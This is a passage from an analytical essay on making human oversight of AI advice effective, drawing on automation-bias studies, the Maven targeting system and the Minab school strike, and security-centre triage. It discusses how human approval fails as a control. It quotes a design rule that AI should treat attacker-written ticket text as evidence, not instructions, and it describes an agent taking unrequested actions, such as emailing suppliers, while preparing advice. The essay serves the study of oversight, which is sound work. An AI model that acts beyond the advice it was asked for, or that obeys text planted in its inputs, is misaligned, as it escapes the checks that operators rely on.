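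The trial was too small to detect such a change. Its designers chose enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. By a rough calculation with the same assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.7% would take more than 80,000 patients. Studying only deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000. For the same reason, the similar numbers of deaths and admissions do not rule out rare harms from the tool.

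The kind of illness matters too. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many conditions in primary care clear up without much treatment. The benefit of noticing anaemia or high blood pressure may also take longer than 14 days to appear.

A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, and the physicians rated those notes. The trial found no clear change in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which suggests that some prescriptions did change. Both explanations are probably partly true. Both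 studies used versions of GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, so they are weak evidence about what a current model would achieve.

The trial also shows the limits of the "left in red" rate as a target. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's responses that carried red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who cleared every alert would therefore sometimes follow bad advice.

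Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, so at least 484 of those came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Messages often contained several recommendations, as in the anaemia case, and a single colour cannot show which ones the clinician accepted. A message with several recommendations should let the reader respond to each one separately.

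## Making human approval a real decision

An operator can press "Confirm" without thinking, even when the message is well written. Many laws and company procedures treat her approval as the main protection against bad AI advice, but it protects people only if she can reach a different conclusion from the AI and act on it.

### Five conditions

An approval is a decision only if the person has time, information, competence, a workable alternative and the freedom to refuse.

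| Condition | In the invented control room | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The operator has ten minutes, and reading the message and calling the field engineer takes four | She approves cases faster than anyone could read them |
| Information | She can see the measured flows, the age of the limit and the crew schedule | She has only the AI's summary |
| Competence | She has practised switching and knows what data the AI lacks | She cannot describe a case in which the advice would be wrong |
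| A workable alternative | She can still wait or ask the supervisor for the 60 MW | The other options have expired by the time she sees the message |
| Freedom to refuse | Her manager does not penalise a well-reasoned refusal, even if the AI turns out to be right | Refusing takes a form and a phone call, while accepting takes one click |

To check the first condition, a company can multiply the number of cases an hour by the minutes each case takes, then divide by 60 to get the number of people it needs. Twelve warnings an hour at ten minutes each would fully occupy two operators. If only one is on duty, she has five minutes for each warning, even if the procedure calls for ten.

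In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Richard Hill argues that whoever authorises an action must have access to the relevant uncertainty and a real chance to alter, limit or refuse the action. Even when everyone does their own job well, the uncertainty may not reach that person, because conditions and doubts drop out as people summarise one another's work. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". For example, an analyst may report with moderate confidence that option A is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available, but the executive reads only that option A is optimal.

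In the control room, the AI might advise switching if the substation is clear. The operator tells the supervisor only that the AI recommends switching, and he agrees without hearing about the crew. A designer can reduce this risk by putting the conditions in a separate field and copying that field into every later summary. Hill's account is a theory without data of its own, but it explains why an organisation should check what reached the approver as well as what the AI produced.

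### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. In experiments, even trained professionals have acted on bad advice because of this bias.

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that general training in AI is not enough to protect against faulty recommendations.

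An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
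|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. A comparison with unaided work is more informative. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level, while correct advice raised it a great deal.

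Time pressure makes the problem worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight in their final judgement when they were short of time. More experienced pathologists relied on it less, but according to the study, this could also lead them to neglect accurate advice.

Human advice can also mislead people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced doctors' accuracy regardless of the label. Advice would therefore still need checking if a human adviser replaced the AI.

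The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which specialists received assessments from a chatbot before seeing patients. The researchers could hardly tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the notes would have looked the same if the doctors had ignored them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an organisation cannot assume that a figure from radiology applies to its own control room.

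### Ignoring good advice

The opposite error is to reject or overlook advice that is right. In 2021, Blomberg and colleagues reported an early example from an operations centre, a trial in Copenhagen. Software monitored about 169,000 emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly chose which alerts the dispatchers saw.

| | Dispatcher saw the alert | Dispatcher did not see it |
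|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The software on its own detected 85.0% of all cardiac arrests in the study, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts, but it did not clearly improve the work of the dispatchers who used it.

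Under-use is only part of the explanation. Dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the flagged arrests without help, which left little room for improvement. Only about one alert in eight was for a real arrest, so they had good reason to be sceptical. But they failed to recognise 22 arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers have little time during a call to examine the basis of an alert, so reducing false alarms might help more than telling them to trust the software.

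Doctors have also gained less from AI than its own performance would suggest. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now old, but the gap still matters because newer models can only help if people take their good advice.

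Radiologists make two mistakes when they combine their own opinion with an AI's, according to research by Agarwal and colleagues discussed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). They give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they overlook that it is partly based on the same information as their own opinion. An operator would make the second mistake if she took the AI's agreement as confirmation when she and the AI had both used the same out-of-date limit.

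*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to use advice too little and novices too much. The same interface may therefore need to make trainees more cautious about AI advice while persuading veterans to use it more. For the same reason, a company should not judge a remedy only by how many wrong recommendations people reject, since they might be rejecting more correct ones too.

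### Four remedies and their costs

**Judging before seeing the advice** keeps the operator's first opinion independent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) classes this as "cognitive forcing", a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps in 2021: deciding first, waiting for the advice, and having to ask for it. Together these reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people rated the most effective designs lowest.

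Deciding first can also make people less willing to change their minds. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined images with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over each case, so the main drawback was that they missed out on good advice. Other doctors have readily changed their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain before and after seeing advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other.

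**Requiring reasons** works if people expect someone to judge the quality of their decisions. In a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000, participants accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help. Writing and reading the reasons takes time, and if nobody reads them, people will soon just write "agree" or "see above".

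**Limiting the pace** reduces time pressure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* found to increase reliance on the AI. Its drawbacks depend on how quickly cases arrive and how much harm a delay causes. An electricity company could hold back low-priority advice so that the operator never has two warnings open at once. An emergency service cannot hold back a cardiac arrest call, so it would have to hire more dispatchers.

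**A second reviewer** has helped less in experiments than one might expect. In another simulation in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation had not flagged.

The mammogram results suggest why. The very experienced radiologists were wrong in 54.5% of cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. If two of them erred independently, both would be wrong in about 30% of those cases. But seeing the same suggestion biases both in the same direction, so the real figure would probably be higher. A second reviewer is more useful if they see the evidence without the AI's advice or the first reviewer's answer.

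For the warning about line A, having the operator judge first seems to offer the most benefit for the time it takes. The screen could show her the flows and limits, let her mark the option she expects to choose, and then reveal the AI's advice, which might take 30 seconds of her ten minutes. An independent second reviewer makes more sense for irreversible decisions. Explanations can help too, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A measured flow that the operator can compare with a second instrument is easier to check than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

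### How a duty to justify overrides shifts authority

Many organisations ask for reasons only when someone rejects the AI's advice. This record-keeping requirement changes which advice people follow, though it looks modest.

Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability q that the AI is wrong. Following bad advice and rejecting good advice would each cause a loss L, and writing a justification costs her c in time and trouble. Following the advice has an expected cost of qL, while rejecting it costs (1 − q)L + c. She gains by rejecting it only if:

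q > 1/2 + c/(2L)

If neither choice needs a justification, a decision-maker rejects the AI's advice whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If she has to justify only rejections, and doing so bothers her 40% as much as an error would, she rejects the advice only when she thinks it is more than 70% likely to be wrong. She will therefore follow advice that she believes has a 60% chance of being wrong. The authority map still lists her as the decision-maker, but the form biases her toward accepting the AI's advice.

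The burden that matters here is the operator's, which may be quite different from the company's. Ten minutes of paperwork is trivial compared with a power cut, but it may not feel that way to a tired operator who thinks her manager will question every override and never question an acceptance.

A trial of antibiotic prescribing shows how strongly such a requirement can affect decisions. Meeker and colleagues reported in 2016 that US clinicians cut unnecessary prescriptions by seven percentage points more than a control group when they had to enter a justification that would appear in the patient's record. This was a good result because the medical evidence strongly favoured not prescribing. Requiring people to justify only one of their options makes sense when an organisation has equally good grounds for its default. If the default is to follow AI advice of uncertain quality, the requirement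 would push people towards wrong answers as well as right ones.

The simplest correction is to ask the same short question, such as "What did you check?", whether the operator accepts or rejects the AI's advice, so that both choices take the same extra effort. If the company cannot do this for every case, it can ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections. Managers also have to read the reasons for both, since the process will still favour accepting the AI's advice if only rejections lead to a meeting.

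### Where people approve in the Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System is a severe test of human approval because it combines AI recommendations, a very fast pace and decisions to kill. Palantir is the main software contractor. A Pentagon official said the system has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the military's targeting process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places forces must not strike. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners write a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders. The Maven software shortens at least some of these stages, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*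 describes it in more detail.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible targets | Labels objects in images and combines many sources of data | Analysts review and validate the labels |
| Select a target | Displays the candidates on a map | A user selects the target, since Pentagon policy requires a human choice |
| Choose how to strike | Ranks aircraft or other assets by time, distance and fuel | A user compares them and picks one |
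| Order the strike | Passes on the order | A user gives it |
| Assess the damage | Shows the sensor feeds | A user monitors the result |

People therefore approve at several points. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour or judgement. It also reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as had been possible before.

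That is one target every 86 seconds. If each target got a ten-minute review, the work would take about seven people deciding for 24 hours without a break, or about 21 working eight-hour shifts. This is only a guide to workload, because the figure counts strikes, and staff may have approved many of the targets earlier. Still, a large military could have given every target a ten-minute check. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on what the reviewers can look up in that time.

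### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT.

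Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial US military inquiry found American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Iranian school. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017.

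In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in court. The US government rejects the findings and has not directly accepted responsibility.

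The role of AI is much less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its full investigation. Torpey relies on a Bloomberg report that cites officials involved in the investigation. They said that Maven received the out-of-date site along with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff had relied too heavily on the system, expecting it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they expected this.

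The same officials described failures unrelated to AI. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. At ten minutes a target, one person could have checked 48 targets in an eight-hour shift.

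Other accounts put less blame on the software. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both accounts are compatible with over-reliance on Maven, because a person can make the final decision while relying on the system for checks it does not perform.

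The Pentagon says that the strike remains under investigation. An official told KEYT in July that the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for data quality or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed that the software had caused the error. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the midterm elections in November. News outlets had reported no release by the end of that month.

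Critics argue that the problem goes beyond one bad record. Defense One concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose after Maven's AI was introduced in Somalia, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. However, the timing alone does not show that the AI caused the rise.

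Critics also cite Maven's accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on Minab because they measure how well software recognises objects in images, and the school was on the list because of an old database entry.

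On the evidence so far, the approvers at Minab clearly lacked information and probably lacked time. The officials said the pace of the campaign had left fewer chances for extra confirmation. More time alone would not have been enough if reviewers had only reread the same record. They needed a current image, the analyst's note or a public map showing the school.

The response has included more AI. Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the new checks draw on different data, but a second model reading the same outdated database would help no more than a second tired reviewer. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions one such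 proposal, an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that would send anomalies to a person.

### Can human oversight legitimise a flawed tool?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Many of the policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm if a person reviews its output or makes the final decision. But the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement therefore leaves much of the risk in place while making the algorithm look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts attention from the officials who chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who failed to correct it.

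Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency adopts the tool. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the person.

Regulators share some of his doubts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in 2025 that many common assumptions about people's ability to monitor automated decisions are too optimistic. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises that human review is meaningful only if reviewers have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation and do not apply it as a matter of routine. Both still expect organisations to use human oversight, but they object to relying on it without checking that it works.

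One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch serious errors. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about each family and could use it to judge for themselves. The study supports keeping people involved where they have independent evidence, which participants in many of the laboratory experiments lacked.

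Another reply is that people can exercise control before any recommendation appears. Hill points out that an organisation can approve the objectives, thresholds and permissions of an automated process and then concentrate on the exceptions. This answers the objection that nobody can inspect every output, but not Green's main point, because the people who approve the policy also need evidence that it is safe.

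The Minab case gives some support to both sides. The strike happened despite a policy that humans select targets, as Green would expect. But the military had removed most of the people whose job was to look for civilian harm, so the strike is weak evidence about what a properly staffed review would have achieved.

Green's burden of proof seems right even if his view of human ability is too pessimistic. An electricity company should not count the operator's approval as a safeguard until it has seen operators catch planted errors in realistic conditions. If they cannot, the company can limit what the AI may recommend or restrict it to actions that are easy to undo. Hill similarly suggests that when an approver cannot get an adequate account of the grounds for a commitment, reducing its scope or irreversibility may be easier to defend than producing more paperwork.

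## Routing advice through shifts, tiers and escalation

A grid operator who approves a switching operation usually sees it through herself. In a security operations centre, where staff watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, a case may pass through four or five people before anyone acts on it. Even if each of them handles their own part well, there may be nobody responsible for the whole case.

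### How a security operations centre works

Detection software raises an alert when activity, such as a login from an unusual country, matches a rule. If the alert needs attention, it becomes a ticket, a record in which staff collect evidence and write their conclusion.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 sorts incoming alerts (triage), tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and examines compromised machines. When shifts change, analysts hand over their open tickets. For a serious attack, the centre declares an incident and puts an incident commander in charge of everyone responding.

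Nearly all security alerts are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large centre where true attacks accounted for only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or ten in every 100,000. Software that correctly classified 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless alerts would pass on nearly all ten attacks, along with about 1,000 false alarms. Analysts cope by skimming for high severity scores or suppressing whole classes of alert, and attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

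### One suspicious login

Suppose the invented electricity company has a security centre, and someone has stolen the password of a maintenance planner who can edit the repair crews' schedule.

| Time | What happens | How the case could lose its owner |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | The planner's account has logged in from two distant countries within 25 minutes. The AI finds that one address belongs to a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, and drafts a ticket marked "probably benign" | The ticket has an author but no owner |
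| 21:50 | A tier 1 analyst messages the planner to ask whether he logged in | She treats the ticket as his to answer, and he is asleep |
| 22:00 | The shift changes. The AI's summary mentions the VPN but not the unanswered message | The outgoing analyst thinks she has handed over an open question, while her replacement sees a case that is almost closed |
| 22:25 | The account opens the server that holds the crew schedule, and the AI drafts a second ticket | Two analysts each own half of the case |
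| 22:35 | Tier 1 sends both tickets to the tier 2 analyst on call, who does not respond | Tier 1 has let go and tier 2 has not taken over |
| 22:55 | Tier 2 confirms the attack and declares an incident | The analyst and the incident commander each expect the other to contain it |
| 23:05 | The commander orders an administrator to isolate the server, which means disconnecting it from the network | Nobody tells the control room that its crew schedule has stopped updating |

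The last gap could kill someone, because the control room's AI might recommend switching at a substation where a crew has just arrived. The commander should be responsible for the decision to isolate the server, but must first reach the control room's shift supervisor, who can stop all remote switching that depends on the schedule.

### How analysts use AI

Vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for security centres. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little evidence about how practitioners use these tools.

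An early field study suggested that security analysts mainly want help understanding evidence. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, starting in May 2023. About 31% concerned computer commands, often asking what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

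Singh and colleagues interpret this as analysts preferring to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but the model had no access to the company's systems and analysts could not give it confidential data, so it could seldom have assessed a whole case. Its explanations also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts could get an opinion without asking for one. The study did not measure whether analysts' decisions became faster or more accurate.

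A more recent tool can gather the evidence itself. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months studying a university's security centre, where two researchers worked as tier 1 analysts. The team built an AI companion that searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the owner of a device and drafts the report. The companion cannot change anything in the centre's systems or close a ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026.

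| Part of the AI's draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The verdict: benign, uncertain or malicious | 72 (67%) |
| The recommended action | 74 (69%) |

Analysts often accepted the AI's evidence but not its judgement. Nearly all their corrections made the case look less serious. Judging by the published counts, they lowered the verdict on 34 tickets and raised it on two. They also deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added a stronger one.

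In many of these cases, the analysts had information the AI lacked. For example, the AI's verdict was uncertain for 15 alerts about a type of network tunnel that students at the university commonly set up. In seven cases, the AI classified the alert as malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues found a clear AI error in only one of these seven and considered the other six to be judgement calls.

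Analysts hardly used the companion until it attached screenshots of its sources, which they could check at a glance. By the last four weeks, they were using it for 48% of the centre's tickets. The three heaviest users said it saved them time. The researchers put the saving at 30–50%, but that figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took by hand.

A larger gap in the study is that nobody independently checked whether the analysts had closed the tickets correctly. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the AI, and three of them handled 100 of the 108. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that scepticism gave way to sustained use after researchers spent six months building AI tools with a multinational company's security staff. Both studies are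 good evidence that analysts will adopt tools they help to design, but they don't establish that a centre with such tools catches more attacks.

### Who owns a ticket, and when it must go up

Every ticket the AI drafts should have a named human owner from the start. The software can assign it to an analyst on shift, who owns it until someone else explicitly accepts it. Pilots and controllers use the same kind of acknowledgement when responsibility returns after a TCAS advisory. If a new alert involves the same account or machine, the software should add it to the existing ticket and notify the owner. In the example, one analyst would then have seen both the strange login and the visit to the server.

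The AI's verdict should not be the only trigger for escalation, because an AI that mistook an attack for a routine login would also keep it away from tier 2. The electricity company could require tier 1 to escalate a ticket in any of these cases:

- The account or machine can affect the power supply or the safety of staff.
- A lookup has failed, and the analyst cannot get the missing evidence another way.
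- The analyst wants to close as benign a case that the AI called malicious.
- The proposed response would interrupt another team's work.
- The ticket has stayed open past its time limit.

The third rule would have sent seven of the university's 108 tickets to a second analyst, while escalating every case the AI was unsure about would have sent 40. A written note about student tunnels could have settled 15 of those 40. But an attacker can set up a tunnel too, so the note should cover only students' own devices and not, for example, a payroll server.

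### What a summary must preserve at handover

Analysts may be tempted to use AI summaries at the end of a shift, when they are tired and have many open tickets. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested such summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or had factual errors. When analysts worked with the AI, they spent less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent. Hahn and colleagues note that this was a controlled experiment, so it did not test summaries under the pressure of a real shift change.

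The outgoing analyst should therefore correct the AI's summary before handing it over. This takes time, so shifts have to overlap by a few minutes.

People lose information as well. On 26 of the university's tickets, analysts deleted the uncertainty the AI had stated. They may have had good reasons, such as knowing about the student tunnels, but a colleague on the next shift could not tell whether the doubt had been resolved. If an analyst removes a doubt, the ticket should record what settled it.

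At 22:00 in the example, the summary should contain the following.

| What to preserve | Content at 22:00 |
|---|---|
| Facts, with their source and time | The login record shows two distant countries within 25 minutes |
| The AI's interpretation, labelled as such | A VPN may explain the second location |
| What nobody has confirmed | Whether the planner uses a VPN |
| Steps taken and replies awaited | Message sent to the planner at 21:50. Phone him at 22:10 if he has not replied |
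| Why the case matters | The account can edit the crew schedule |
| Next owner | The incoming analyst, once she accepts the ticket |

Giving a source for each fact also makes made-up facts easier to find. The university's AI once named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. An analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

An attacker may have written some of the text in a ticket, such as a file name or an email subject. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, argue that an AI should treat such text as evidence and never as instructions, and that its interpretation should be kept separate from verified findings. Their framework is a design proposal not yet tested in full production, but both rules would be sensible for a handover summary.

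### When nobody acknowledges an alert

At 22:35, the tier 1 analyst has sent a notification, but she still owns the case because nobody has accepted it. The company needs a timetable for escalating it. For example, the system could call a second tier 2 analyst after five minutes, the shift lead after ten and the security manager after 15. The last step should reach a person with the authority to act, or a named deputy, because a message to a shared mailbox can sit unread all night.

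The attacker keeps access while calls are being made, so the company also has to decide what the analyst may do in the meantime. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and found that they disagreed about automated responses. One analyst considered them too risky. Another thought delay was worse, arguing that an administrator can unlock a mistakenly locked account the next day.

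Who should decide depends on the action. Locking the planner's account overnight causes little disruption and is easy to undo, so the company could let any tier 1 analyst do it without approval. Isolating the server affects the control room and should wait for the commander. If nobody has the commander's role yet, the shift lead should take it temporarily, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the most serious decision when it is needed.

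### Letting the AI close low-risk alerts

A centre can let the AI close alerts it considers harmless or require an analyst to review each one. The main argument for automatic closure is volume. The fastest of the university's three main users took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the AI's help. At that speed, reviewing 200 alerts a day would take about three eight-hour shifts, but reviewing 10,000 would take nearly 160. If a large centre officially requires analysts to review every alert, they will probably skim them.

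A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company already uses an AI application to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, the kind that began the invented case. Most of the other practitioners preferred an AI that assists analysts to one that decides.

The university study offers limited support for automatic closure. Its counts imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the AI's benign verdicts, but they had seen the AI's verdict first, and no one rechecked the tickets. Even if the 38 had been a random sample, reviewed independently, the result would be compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 8%.

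High accuracy would not settle the question either. If only 0.01% of alerts are real attacks, software that closed every alert without examining it would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every attack. The share of real attacks that the AI closes is what matters, and random checks are a slow way to estimate it. Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is an attack, and the AI wrongly closes one attack in ten. If analysts recheck 100 closed alerts a day, they will find a missed attack about once every 1,000 days. Planting simulated attacks would give an estimate much sooner.

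The evidence for requiring an analyst on each alert is no better. Practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks. One manager described how people start skipping the review because the tool usually works, and the AI gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A majority wanted the AI to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, but this would add to the overload that makes people skip checks.

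These interviews record opinions and do not measure how often anyone missed an attack. The researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list of risks, and the volunteers may have been more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Field evidence is scarce throughout this area. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small minority of their 87 core studies came from real operations.

Without better evidence, it is safest to decide by type of alert whether to allow automatic closure. It seems reasonable when the AI can confirm a known harmless cause from a source the attacker cannot easily alter, and a mistake would do little damage. The software should also reopen the alert if the same account or machine causes another. The planner's login does not qualify for automatic closure because attackers can use VPNs too, and the account can change a schedule that protects repair crews.

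### Who answers for an attack in a closed alert

One security chief listed the analyst, the centre's manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates when asking Thurner and colleagues, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" At the university, the analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI gave her wrong information. This is fair if she had the time and evidence to notice the mistake. If her manager gave her 300 tickets in an eight-hour shift, she had 96 seconds for each, and the manager should answer for the workload.

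When software closes an alert, no analyst has made a decision about it. The manager who approved automatic closure for that type of alert should therefore answer for the result, and the authority map needs a row that records this. The analyst on shift should answer only for the alerts that reached her.

Suppose the AI had closed the alert on the planner's login at 21:40 because of the VPN, and the attacker had then altered the crew schedule. An inquiry should begin with whoever decided that a VPN was reason enough to close an alert about that account, because the night shift would never have seen the alert.

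## Setting limits when an AI acts as well as advises

When software closes a security alert by itself, it has acted, even if everyone in the security centre still thinks of it as an adviser. Any system that makes recommendations can go from advising to acting when someone turns on an automatic setting to save time. The authority map then no longer matches what happens.

### How advice becomes action

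**The recommendation runs by default.** The electricity company could let the AI buy the 60 MW at 14:20 unless the shift supervisor objects. He moves from the "approves" column to "may stop it", and the AI appears under "acts". His silence counts as consent, even if he never saw the message. He should answer for failing to stop a purchase only if he had a real chance to notice it, and whoever chose the default should answer for purchases he had no such chance to notice. The company should not use this arrangement for switching at the substation, because his silence would not show that the repair crew has left.

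**A person approves a class of actions in advance.** The supervisor could instead approve every purchase of up to 9,000 euros that relieves a predicted overload. The map then needs a new row for this standing approval, with the supervisor as its owner. He answers for the rule and its conditions, but he no longer judges each case. If he would want to know about a coming storm, the rule has to require the AI to ask him when one is forecast.

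**An agent acts while preparing its advice.** An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email or a database. If the operator asks an agent for the cheapest way to relieve line A, it might email three generators for prices and so reveal to the market that the company needs power. The advice on her screen would look the same whether or not the agent had sent those emails.

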